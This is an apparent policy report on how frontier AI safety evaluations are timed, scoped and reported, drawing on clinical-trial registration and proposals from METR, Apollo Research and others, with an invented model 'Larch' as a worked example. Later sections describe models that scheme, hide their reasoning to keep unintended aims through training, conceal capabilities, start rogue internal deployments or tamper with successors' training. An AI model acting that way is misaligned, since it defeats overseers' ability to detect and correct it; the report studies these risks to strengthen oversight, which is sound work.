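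Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2. They accept that deeper access brings security risks, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a helpful-only model. But they think developers can probably manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and practices from other industries. They add that it is too early to be confident about AL3, because companies have never tried giving outsiders white-box access to closed models.

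The levels include access to checkpoints, but none requires that any of them be the version the developer releases. A developer could therefore provide AL3 in full and then train the model for another month before releasing it.

### Twenty business days in Europe's code and the evaluators' standard

The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's third appendix describes a period of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". In the Code, systemic risks are large-scale risks such as biological attacks and loss of control over AI.

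This wording is looser than Charnock and colleagues suggest when they describe it at one point as a requirement to give evaluators 20 business days for most evaluations. "Most" lets a developer argue that its risk or method is an exception, and "appropriate" is weaker than "necessary". The sentence also concerns only the length of the period, so a developer might meet it with four weeks of access even if the evaluators worked for just one of them.

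The Code also sets timing rules for the developer's own assessments. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at trigger points, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. These resemble the trigger points in the companies' early policies, except that each signatory chooses its own. Signatories must also update the risk report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

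Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation, and the standard recommends that they see relevant system prompts, training information, known vulnerabilities and earlier internal results. If customers will be able to fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes AEF-1 as stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems".

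This formulation is more useful than the Code's in one respect, because it reserves the long period for models that differ greatly from those evaluators already know. But if the developer decides which models are substantially novel, an evaluator's guarantee depends on the same kind of judgment that the word "material" requires in Google DeepMind's rule for retesting.

### What a report should state about the tests

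Readers also need to know what the evaluators and the developer did. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. The group included staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report can earn one point, half a point or nothing on each. The score measures only how well the developer has described its tests, so a report on poor tests can get full marks if it gives readers enough detail to see that they are poor.

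To get half a point for identifying the tested model, a developer must name the versions it tested and state whether any was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. If it tested only earlier or alternative versions, it gets the full point by also estimating how far their capabilities differ from those of the released model. It could make this estimate by running both on a benchmark that is still difficult for them, or by describing the later training and its likely effects. For the full point, Larch's developer would have to publish an estimate of the gap between checkpoints C and D, which the argument from equivalence depends on.

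For elicitation, the half point requires a list of methods, including the prompts, the tools and how the developer sampled answers. The full point requires much more detail, such as any fine-tuning data, how staff designed the prompts, and the limits on the model's running time and output length. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report that mentions six full-time researchers working for eight weeks, but their rule for the full point does not list staff time. The checklist includes the time allowed for interpreting results before deployment, but it has no item on why testing stopped or how long outside evaluators had the model. Larch's developer could therefore score very well on STREAM without telling readers whether it stopped at 18 tasks because of the score, the release date or an earlier plan.

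Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025). For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria that applied, 8 were fully satisfied by at least one report and another 8 were at least partly satisfied by at least one. None of the reports met the remaining 7, which included full details of elicitation, an example test question, and a statement of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

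The descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria than these totals suggest, because they had different strengths. The best-described test in the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-described test in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress, but it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, gave both models the harder version, in which they must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did not explain why it chose the easier format, but it was not concealing the choice, since it had stated which format it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only later. Still, someone who read only OpenAI's card would have missed a real difference in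 a dangerous area.

Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold elicitation details because these could help attackers or competitors. They propose that a developer show the details to an independent body, which would publicly confirm that the work followed good practice. Their comparison is limited because they helped write the standard they were applying, the three reports came out before it existed, and they thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. The comparison is good evidence about the most detailed reports of spring 2025 and weaker evidence about those of late 2026.

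### Delay, and a model that keeps changing

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the main objections from the developers' side. Longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the version the evaluators received is no longer close to the one the public gets.

The delay could be substantial. Suppose Larch's developer finishes checkpoint D just before the planned release on Monday 12 April, then gives it to outsiders for 20 business days. The earliest release date is then 10 May, four weeks later. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5, and four weeks is more than a third of that interval. If the developer avoids the delay by handing over an earlier checkpoint, the second objection applies. The developer can give outsiders the full period with the final version and keep the release date only if it stops training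 the model a month early.

The evaluators answer in part that developers can reduce the burden. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards to shorten negotiations over terms, and a staff member to coordinate the work. They also suggest matching access to risk, but this does little to reduce the delay, because even their lowest level, meant for minor updates, includes 20 business days. AEF-1 would delay fewer releases, because it is limited to substantially novel systems.

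A developer could also split the period between two checkpoints. Larch's outside testers could spend 15 business days on checkpoint C, from 22 March to 9 April, and the following week repeating their most important tests on D. This would delay the release by one week, to 19 April. The AI Security Institute set a modest precedent when it later confirmed its findings on Opus 4.6. Larch is probably too close to its threshold for such a short check of D to be enough, but one might be enough for a weaker model.

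Any such arrangement has to identify exactly which version is being tested. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the exact weights, so any further training would change it. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. This would also protect against risks from internal use, which a guarantee tied to the public release does not cover. Partly because of these internal risks, some evaluators now want to work inside companies throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this, and GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with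 reports at least every quarter.

The evaluators also answer that testing is meant to cause some delay. If the launch date is fixed and the outside results arrive two days before it, the developer can add a paragraph to the system card but has little time to change the model or its safeguards. A guaranteed period gives the developer time to act on a bad result. It would be more useful if developers also agreed in advance what to do when the testing time runs out without a result, as it did for Apollo. The developer could extend the testing, apply the safeguards for the next threshold, or release the model with a statement that the outside assessment was inconclusive. Anthropic did the last of these with Opus 4.6, and a minimum of 20 business days would not by itself have required it to do otherwise.

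## The case for a schedule fixed and registered in advance

Before a clinical trial begins, researchers must state in a public register what they will measure and when, and write into the trial's plan the conditions for stopping early. Medicine adopted these rules after drug companies repeatedly published the favourable part of a trial and left out the rest. Two trials of arthritis painkillers, both published in 2000, show how much a company could gain by choosing the cutoff date for its own data.

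### Two arthritis trials

Traditional painkillers such as ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, which sometimes bleed or perforate. In the late 1990s drug companies began selling COX-2 inhibitors, which they hoped would relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. Pharmacia, which made the COX-2 inhibitor celecoxib, funded a large safety study called CLASS. It ran from September 1998 to March 2000 at 386 sites in the United States and Canada, according to Relias Media's *Celecoxib*. Of the 7,968 patients who took at least one dose, half received celecoxib and the others received ibuprofen or a similar drug, diclofenac.

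The study's report, *Gastrointestinal toxicity with celecoxib*, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in September 2000 and covered six months of treatment. The combined yearly rate of ulcers that only caused symptoms and serious complications such as bleeding was 2.08% for celecoxib and 3.54% for the older drugs. For complications alone, the rates were 0.76% and 1.45%, a difference that could more easily be due to chance.

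Jüni, Rutjes and Dieppe (2002), in *Are selective COX 2 inhibitors superior to traditional non steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs?*, compared this report with the original trial protocols and with fuller data held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The report had merged the first six months of two longer trials, one comparing celecoxib with ibuprofen for up to 15 months and the other comparing it with diclofenac for up to 12. The protocols named complications as the main outcome. Under them, the company could claim a difference only if celecoxib differed significantly both from the two older drugs combined and from each one separately.

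Celecoxib failed this test on the full data. About 0.5% of celecoxib patients had complications, compared with 0.6% of the others, and almost all the complications in the second half of the trials occurred in celecoxib users. Those later months mattered because the FDA had worried that COX-2 inhibitors might interfere with ulcer healing and so cause long-term complications. The researchers already had the full results when they submitted the article, but they neither mentioned them there nor told the journal about them.

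They later defended the six-month cut-off by arguing that the patients most likely to develop complications had dropped out of the groups on older drugs in greater numbers, which made those drugs look safer in the later months. Dropout was a problem, since only 57% of patients received six months of treatment. But Jüni and colleagues found that it had risen gradually, with no jump after six months, and that withdrawal rates had stayed roughly constant in each group. The same reasoning could have supported a cut-off at four or nine months. Readers can give it little weight because the investigators offered it only after seeing the results.

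Pharmacia and Pfizer partly conceded the point in *Kritiken ger inte en rättvis bild av studieresultatet* ("The criticism does not give a fair picture of the study's result"), a 2002 letter to a Swedish medical journal. They wrote that the article should have explained more clearly why the study's steering committee preferred the six-month data. By then, buyers had ordered about 30,000 reprints of the original report, and celecoxib's sales had grown from $2.6 billion in 2000 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Jüni and colleagues reported that most of the 58 physicians at a workshop in December 2001 had not realised the trial was seriously biased.

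The other trial, VIGOR, compared Merck's COX-2 inhibitor rofecoxib (Vioxx) with naproxen in more than 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The New England Journal of Medicine published the results in November 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had significantly fewer serious stomach events but more heart attacks. According to the 2010 review *Reporting bias in medical research*, the article attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen.

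Merck had counted stomach events up to 9 March 2000 but heart events only up to 10 February. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks after the earlier date. The article's data had 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of 4.25. Including the three missing patients raises the rofecoxib count to 20 and the ratio to 5. The omission also affected the reassuring claim that the extra risk fell only on patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts, since none of the three belonged to that group.

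The journal's editors published an expression of concern in December 2005, a year after Merck had withdrawn the drug because another trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The VIGOR authors replied that the three cases fell after a cut-off date set in advance. In 2006 the editors responded that Merck had chosen the date shortly before the trial ended and had not told them or the academic authors.

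VIGOR is the more instructive case for AI because it shows that a date chosen in advance offers little protection if nobody outside the company knows about it. Without breaking any rule, the developer of the invented model Larch could do something similar by reporting useful skills such as coding from the released checkpoint D and computer-intrusion scores from the earlier checkpoint C. *Manipulation of Data in Favour of COX-2-Inhibitors in CLASS and VIGOR*, published in the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm, accused both manufacturers of trying to gain time to establish their products. Outsiders can rarely prove such a motive, and most of the rules medicine adopted do not require them to.

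### How medicine responded

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals, including JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine, would publish a trial only if its researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The policy applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005. The announcement came three months after New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline over unpublished trials of an antidepressant in children.

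A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for most drug trials after the earliest phase. It is slightly looser than the editors' policy because it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. Researchers must name the main outcome and when they will measure it, such as "ulcer complications at 12 months". They must also post summary results within a year of last measuring that outcome, although they can get more time in some cases, such as while a company seeks approval for a new drug. Compliance has been uneven. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see whether someone changed the outcome during the trial.

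Researchers sometimes have good reason to stop a trial early, because a drug is clearly harming or helping patients. But if they check the results often and stop at the first good one, they are more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. The protocol therefore fixes the number of interim looks and the strength of evidence needed at each. Under one common scheme with five looks, the evidence must be overwhelming at the first look and only a little stronger than usual at the last.

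In many large clinical trials, an independent data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, sees the running results instead of the company and recommends whether to continue. This keeps the results from people who have an interest in when the trial stops. At Larch's developer, the head of testing sees the results and also has an interest in when testing stops.

Many journals expect researchers who publish a trial to follow CONSORT, a reporting checklist revised in 2025. Researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, and why the trial stopped if it ended early. They should also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes and analyses, and give the dates of follow-up for both benefits and harms. If the VIGOR authors had reported those dates accurately, readers would have seen that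 Merck stopped counting heart events a month early.

### Declared assumptions and filed checkpoints

No published proposal would apply this whole set of rules to dangerous-capability evaluations, but several contain parts of it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) starts from the point that a model can fail a test and still be unsafe. A developer that concludes from failed tests that a model is safe has to assume that its staff considered every serious threat, that a model unable to do the test tasks would also be unable to do the dangerous ones, and that staff drew out the model's full ability. To rely on today's tests for future models, the developer must also assume, for example, that warning signs will appear well before the danger itself and that tests will be frequent enough to catch them.

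Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify these assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if the experts found them inadequate. This rule is demanding because Barnett and Thiergart think many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified. They are more hopeful about elicitation for human misuse risks, since testers can have helpful-only models and fine-tuning while the public has only monitored access. For the risk of a model acting on its own, testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and it is unclear how they could show that they had.

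Under this approach, developers would have to defend their elicitation budgets in public. But Barnett and Thiergart set no date by which a developer must write its justification. After seeing a score of 18, Larch's developer could write a plausible account of why eleven days of elicitation were enough, much as the CLASS paper did for six months. Readers would have far more reason to believe the same account if the developer had filed it on 1 March.

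annawang's scheme of filed hashes and a fixed wait before internal use, initially 10 days, would supply a dated record, although of the model rather than the test plan. The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty, and a minimum level of capability keeps harmless models out of the scheme. In an emergency the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as damage that another model is already causing.

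Training can continue during the wait. annawang considered a stricter version that would also delay the next checkpoint, but rejected it partly because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. This is a sensible choice for a rule that depends on developers volunteering versions of their models. But waiting alone satisfies the rule, so a developer could test for two days and leave the checkpoint idle for the other eight.

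Checking a hash also requires access to the weights, which customers who use a model over the internet don't have. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that outsiders also cannot currently confirm that the system in a safety report is the one they are using, or that the record of its tests is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems, for which reproducible builds give each component a hash that others can check.

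METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) called for earlier tests of dangerous capabilities because of the risks from internal use and theft. A LessWrong post, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, argues for letting outsiders examine intermediate checkpoints. It focuses on models that secretly pursue their own aims, and warns that we should not assume testers could reliably detect this in the final version.

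Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want papers at the machine-learning conference to list each safety claim with the evidence needed to check it and the uncertainty that comes from changing checkpoints or elicitation choices. Authors would publish that evidence by default, including checkpoint identifiers, or show it to a confidential panel if publication were too dangerous. If they could do neither, they could no longer use the claim to argue that a model is below a threshold. This penalty would be useful for system cards too, although Vishwarupe and colleagues propose it only for conference papers.

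### Amodei's waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different sort of wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It outlines five principles for legislation, including required risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under the speed limit, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic also voluntarily committed that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

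The gap between the two figures drew immediate comment. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), described the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep pace with rivals. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if loss of control of AI were six model generations away, six waits of 14 days would delay it by only 84 days. Amodei has called the wait a first small step and an experiment, and has said Anthropic may lengthen it.

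Forecasters have tried to estimate how much time the waits would gain.

| Wait | Estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | AI Futures Project | Delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | AI Futures Project | Delays the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks |
| 60 days | Gould and Bostock | Delays superintelligence by 126 days |
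| 14 days | Gould and Bostock | Delays superintelligence by 37 days |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and its figures come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. According to Gould and Bostock, the delay is short because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which annawang cites as a forerunner of the hash proposal, includes a stricter idea that would widen this gap by allowing only AI trained at least nine months earlier to assist AI research.

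All these calculations concern the pace of AI research, but for evaluation, the amount of testing that could fit into a wait matters more. Fourteen calendar days contain 10 working days, half the period the European Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Sixty days contain more than 40 working days, enough for a full evaluation and a repeat. But neither wait requires anyone to spend the time testing, and staff could use the model for other internal work from the first day. Amodei's separate principle on risk assessments comes closer to a testing rule. In the passage Lifland quotes, companies would have to complete an assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

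Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest to work on security and safeguards, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. If a developer can postpone a training run for safety, it can hardly describe a launch date as a fixed constraint on testing.

### A model schedule

A schedule based on both medicine and these proposals might contain nine items. In the table, "Synthesis" marks a rule, or part of a rule, that no source proposes for AI evaluations.

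| Item | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filing date | Before the first dangerous-capability test of a new model, the developer files its whole plan with an auditor and publishes a summary and the plan's hash | Synthesis, based on trial registration |
| Trigger points | Tests are due before internal use, after a set rise in quick-test scores, and when the release candidate is ready | METR and Amodei for internal use; early company policies and the AI Security Institute for the rest |
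| Choice of checkpoint | The developer files a hash of every checkpoint it tests or uses, always tests the release candidate, and counts the highest score from any checkpoint | annawang for hashes; Anthropic's practice for the highest score; synthesis as a binding rule |
| Elicitation budget | The plan sets minimum staff time, computing, tools and attempts per task, and gives reasons for them | Barnett and Thiergart for the reasons; synthesis for the fixed minimums |
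| Stopping rule | The developer may declare a threshold reached at any time, but may claim a model is below it only after spending the whole budget and then only if scores have levelled off | Synthesis, based on planned interim looks |
| Retest after further training | Staff test the new version again, briefly if the old score was far below the threshold and in full if it was close | Synthesis; the AI Security Institute's check on Claude Opus 4.6 is a precedent for the brief version |
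| Report of every run | The developer lists all tests on all checkpoints, including those it abandoned and those that outsiders ran | Synthesis, prompted by Tang on incomplete records and Vishwarupe and colleagues on listing claims |
| Log of deviations | Staff record each departure from the plan, with its date and reason, and the developer publishes the log | CONSORT 2025 for trials; synthesis for AI tests |
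| Publication deadline | The report is due at release or 30 days after the last scheduled test, whichever is earlier, even if the developer never releases the model | Synthesis; US trial law for the principle, Anthropic's rule on internal models for the 30 days |

Developers reasonably object to fixed calendar dates because a training run may finish late or fail. A plan can instead tie each test to an event, such as the end of pretraining or the day before internal use begins, and the auditor can record the date of that event. If better tests appear after the plan is filed, staff can add them and log the change. Anyone reading the log could distinguish this from dropping a test after it produced a high score.

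Some details would have to stay confidential, because a list of intrusion tasks might help attackers, and because staff could no longer use published tasks for testing. When the auditor or the developer later reveals the plan, readers can check it against its hash to confirm that nobody has altered it. They can do the same if only the safe parts are revealed, provided those parts have their own hashes. A hash alone would not prevent a developer from filing two plans and revealing the more convenient one, so the auditor would have to accept only one plan per model and number any amendments.

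The stopping rule is the part of the plan that differs most from its medical counterpart. Because the main concern is missing a danger, the rule makes it easier to stop when a model reaches the threshold than when it falls short. Staff can stop and report that the model has reached the threshold even on the first morning, but they have to continue if scores are still rising when the budget runs out. The plan also needs an upper limit on testing. If scores are still rising at that limit, the developer reports the result as inconclusive and applies the safeguards meant for a model above the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar default for doubtful cases.

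A developer could get around this rule by working hard for a week and then doing very little until the score levelled off. The minimum budget therefore has to apply to every week of testing, including extensions. A level score is also imperfect evidence that a model can do no better, because a new tool may raise the score again.

A registered plan can still be a bad one. Larch's developer could file a budget of one person for two days, keep to it and claim that its model was safe. Review by outside experts, which Barnett and Thiergart propose, would be the main protection against this. It would be most useful before the tests start, when the developer can still increase the budget. But even without a review, readers could see how small the budget was, which they could not learn from the card in the original Larch example.

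### Larch under the schedule

In January 2027, Larch's developer files a plan for its 40 computer-intrusion tasks, with thresholds at 20 and 32 solved tasks. Each main round of testing will last at least 10 working days, with four staff and 50 attempts per task. Under the plan, scores have levelled off if the last five working days of a round add no more than one solved task. If they add more, staff continue for another five days, up to 20 working days in total.

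The plan also sets a margin of 6 tasks, twice the standard error of about 3. If a checkpoint's score is at least 6 tasks below a threshold, staff can retest a later version in one week. If the score is closer, they must repeat the full round. All the scores are invented, and those up to 2 April come from the original example.

| Date (2027) | Event | Consequence under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | The developer files the plan and publishes its hash | Later changes go into the log |
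| 1 February | The developer files the hash of checkpoint A; staff start testing it | No internal use yet |
| 15 February | Staff have finished 10 working days of tests; internal use begins | The 10-day wait that annawang suggests as a starting point has also passed |
| 8 March | Outside testers receive checkpoint B | Their results will appear in the report |
| 22 March | Staff start the main tests on checkpoint C, which solves 13 tasks | |
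| 24 March | Staff adopt a tool that is not in the plan | They log the change |
| 26 March | C solves 16 | |
| 2 April | C solves 18 | The minimum budget is spent, but the week added 2 tasks, so testing continues |
| 9 April | C solves 19; the developer finishes checkpoint D and files its hash | Testing of C can stop, but 19 is too close to 20 for a brief retest |
| 12 April | Staff begin a full round on D | The original release date passes |
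| 16 April | D solves 20 | The developer declares the first threshold reached |
| 23 April | D solves 21 | Scores have levelled off, well below 32 |
| 10 May | Release, with stronger safeguards; the developer publishes the report | The deadline would have been 23 May |

In the original example, the developer released D on 12 April with a card that reported 18 out of 40. The schedule would have prevented that card because it would not have allowed staff to stop on 2 April, while the score was still climbing, or the developer to use C's score for D without a retest. Management could still have insisted on releasing D on 12 April, but the developer would have had to report the missing tests and could not have claimed that D was below the threshold.

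The log also lets readers distinguish histories that looked identical before. If the head of testing had stopped at 18 because another week might bring the score to 20, the log would show that a required extension never took place. If staff had run out of time, it would show the same missing extension with a stated reason. The developer would lose the claim in either case. If the developer had originally planned eleven days for good reasons, readers could find those reasons in a document filed before the first test. If B had scored 21, the developer could not have replaced that score with the later 18 from C.

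The plan should freely allow changes like the new tool of 24 March, which increased the effort staff put into eliciting the model's abilities and so could only make a safety claim harder to support. If the developer decided to halve the number of attempts, it would record that decision in the same log, but it could not make the safety claim unless it later restored the full number.

The schedule delayed Larch's release by four weeks, two for testing and two for the developer to install its safeguards. A weaker model would have been delayed less. If C had solved 9 tasks on both 26 March and 2 April, staff would have finished the main tests on 2 April, retested D from 12 to 16 April, and cleared it for release on 19 April if the score had stayed low. A 60-day wait before internal use would instead have kept staff from using checkpoint A until 2 April. A 90-day wait would have kept them from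 using it until 2 May, after the original release date.

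## The case for assessment that does not wait for a release

Even under the fixed schedule, Larch's developer did its most thorough testing in the last weeks before release. Some evaluators think this is too late, because by then staff have been using the model for some time, and warning signs that appeared during training may have disappeared. They want outsiders to assess each company at regular intervals, or to follow its training runs as they happen, regardless of what it plans to release.

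### What a test before release can miss

Apollo Research gives internal use as one reason not to wait for a release. A misaligned model could start running inside the company without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any customer sees it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model and how staff respond when it behaves badly. Testing the model alone would reveal little about these procedures, no matter when the test took place. Apollo Research also argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

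Apollo Research's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* (5 July 2026) argues that signs of scheming may disappear before training ends. A scheming model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Suppose a model partway through training writes in its reasoning that it will behave well for now so that training does not change its aims. After more training, it may follow the same strategy without writing it down. Or staff may notice the passage and train the model to produce better-looking reasoning, which could remove the evidence but leave the aim. In either case, testers might be unable to distinguish the final checkpoint from a model that had never schemed.

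This argument is stronger for a model's inclinations than for its abilities. If a model can break into a computer network halfway through training, it can usually still do so at the end, and often better. A capability test on the released version would therefore find most of what an earlier test would have found, unless the model had learned to hide what it could do. Internal use is a better reason to test early for dangerous capabilities.

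### METR's fixed window

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess whether the AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot that followed, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

All four companies had the same assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to the most capable model or models it had internally at the time, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared private information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what private information it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

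METR examined whether AI agents already in use at these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole, so a company could not keep a powerful model out of the assessment by not releasing it. METR designed the assessment to recur periodically, regardless of the companies' releases.

The shared window limits each company's choice of date. A developer that sets its own test dates can wait until staff have fixed an embarrassing fault. Participants in METR's pilot could not do this, although any of them could have left the pilot without public notice.

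Fixed windows also leave gaps. If METR had assessed Larch's developer on the same dates in 2027, it would have received checkpoint A, which staff began using on 15 February, and perhaps checkpoint B. METR would have learned much more about risks inside the company than it could from the system card, but it could not have determined whether D, released in April, was below the threshold. METR's next exercise began in August 2026, at least four and a half months after the first window closed. A company that replaces its models as quickly as Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.5 could start using a model and retire it between two windows.

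A company that knows the dates could also avoid using its strongest checkpoint until the window closes, though it would lose some weeks of work with it. METR could make this harder by choosing the dates without telling the company in advance and asking for a list of every checkpoint, perhaps with the hashes that annawang proposes.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice. The companies could still remove or anonymise their private information, and METR disclosed a removal only when it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that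 were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It explained that it takes no payment for this work but depends on good working relationships with the companies to do it.

### The second exercise, and three reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. Around the end of that period, METR published three pieces about Anthropic, with considerably different terms of access.

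Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined one part of Anthropic's August report. They called their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on extensive private data that Anthropic had shared. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it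 published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but readers had to take much more of that judgement on trust.

METR's second review of the August report, published the same day, 5 November, shows how late a periodic assessment can be. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then. Readers learned this 113 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. If METR had been reviewing a release, Anthropic could have delayed it until the review was finished. A review of past months isn't tied to a release, so somebody has to decide separately what a bad result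 should stop.

### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research proposes bringing outsiders in earlier. In a training-run assessment, outsiders would examine the post-training that leads up to a major release, including how the developer reacts to any warning signs. *we need 3rd party training run assessments* describes three forms of assessment, which require different kinds of access.

In checkpoint tests, evaluators study versions of a model saved during training but do not see the training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or it can let evaluators query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because evaluators can follow up on a strange answer. Apollo Research thinks developers should try the simpler option, where the developer runs the tests, right away. However, the developer can then choose which checkpoints to include, so evaluators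 would have to trust that it had not left out a worrying one.

Data inspections cover what the model learned from, such as example answers, practice tasks, the scoring system that rewarded it, and records of its attempts. Evaluators could use these to find out whether training had rewarded scheming, which they cannot establish by testing a checkpoint. They could also see whether the problem came from one faulty dataset, which would be fairly easy to fix, or from incentives spread across hundreds of tasks. Because this material is among a company's most valuable, Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Alternatively, evaluators could write instructions for an automated grader, and the developer would run it on its data and report the scores.

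In a process review, the developer gives evaluators a record of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. This record would resemble the log of deviations in the fixed schedule, but would cover training as well as testing. Each correction may be reasonable on its own, but a developer that repeatedly trains away whatever its tests detect may end up with a model that passes the tests and still has the underlying fault. Apollo Research expects companies to share these records more readily than data, but admits that nobody yet knows how much such correction is acceptable.

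Any of this could happen during training rather than between the end of training and the launch. Apollo Research therefore does not expect training-run assessments to slow releases, and suggests ignoring the release schedule at first while evaluators learn how to do them. This answers the developers' main complaint about a minimum of 20 business days, but only if the evaluators find nothing serious. If they do, the company might have to spend time repeating part of the training. Studying an old run would cause no delay, but it would reveal little about the model the company was about to release.

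The proposal depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training than in the finished model. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" about this premise but considers it likely, and argues that even a plausible case for it would justify making the assessments routine. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so evaluators would not know how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. Pilots would therefore be useful, but there is little basis for treating a clean assessment as evidence that a model is safe.

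### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies promised in September 2026 to give outsiders roughly the access an employee has, so that they could examine how the companies train, test and deploy models. Anthropic made such a pledge, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if companies gave little weight to the findings.

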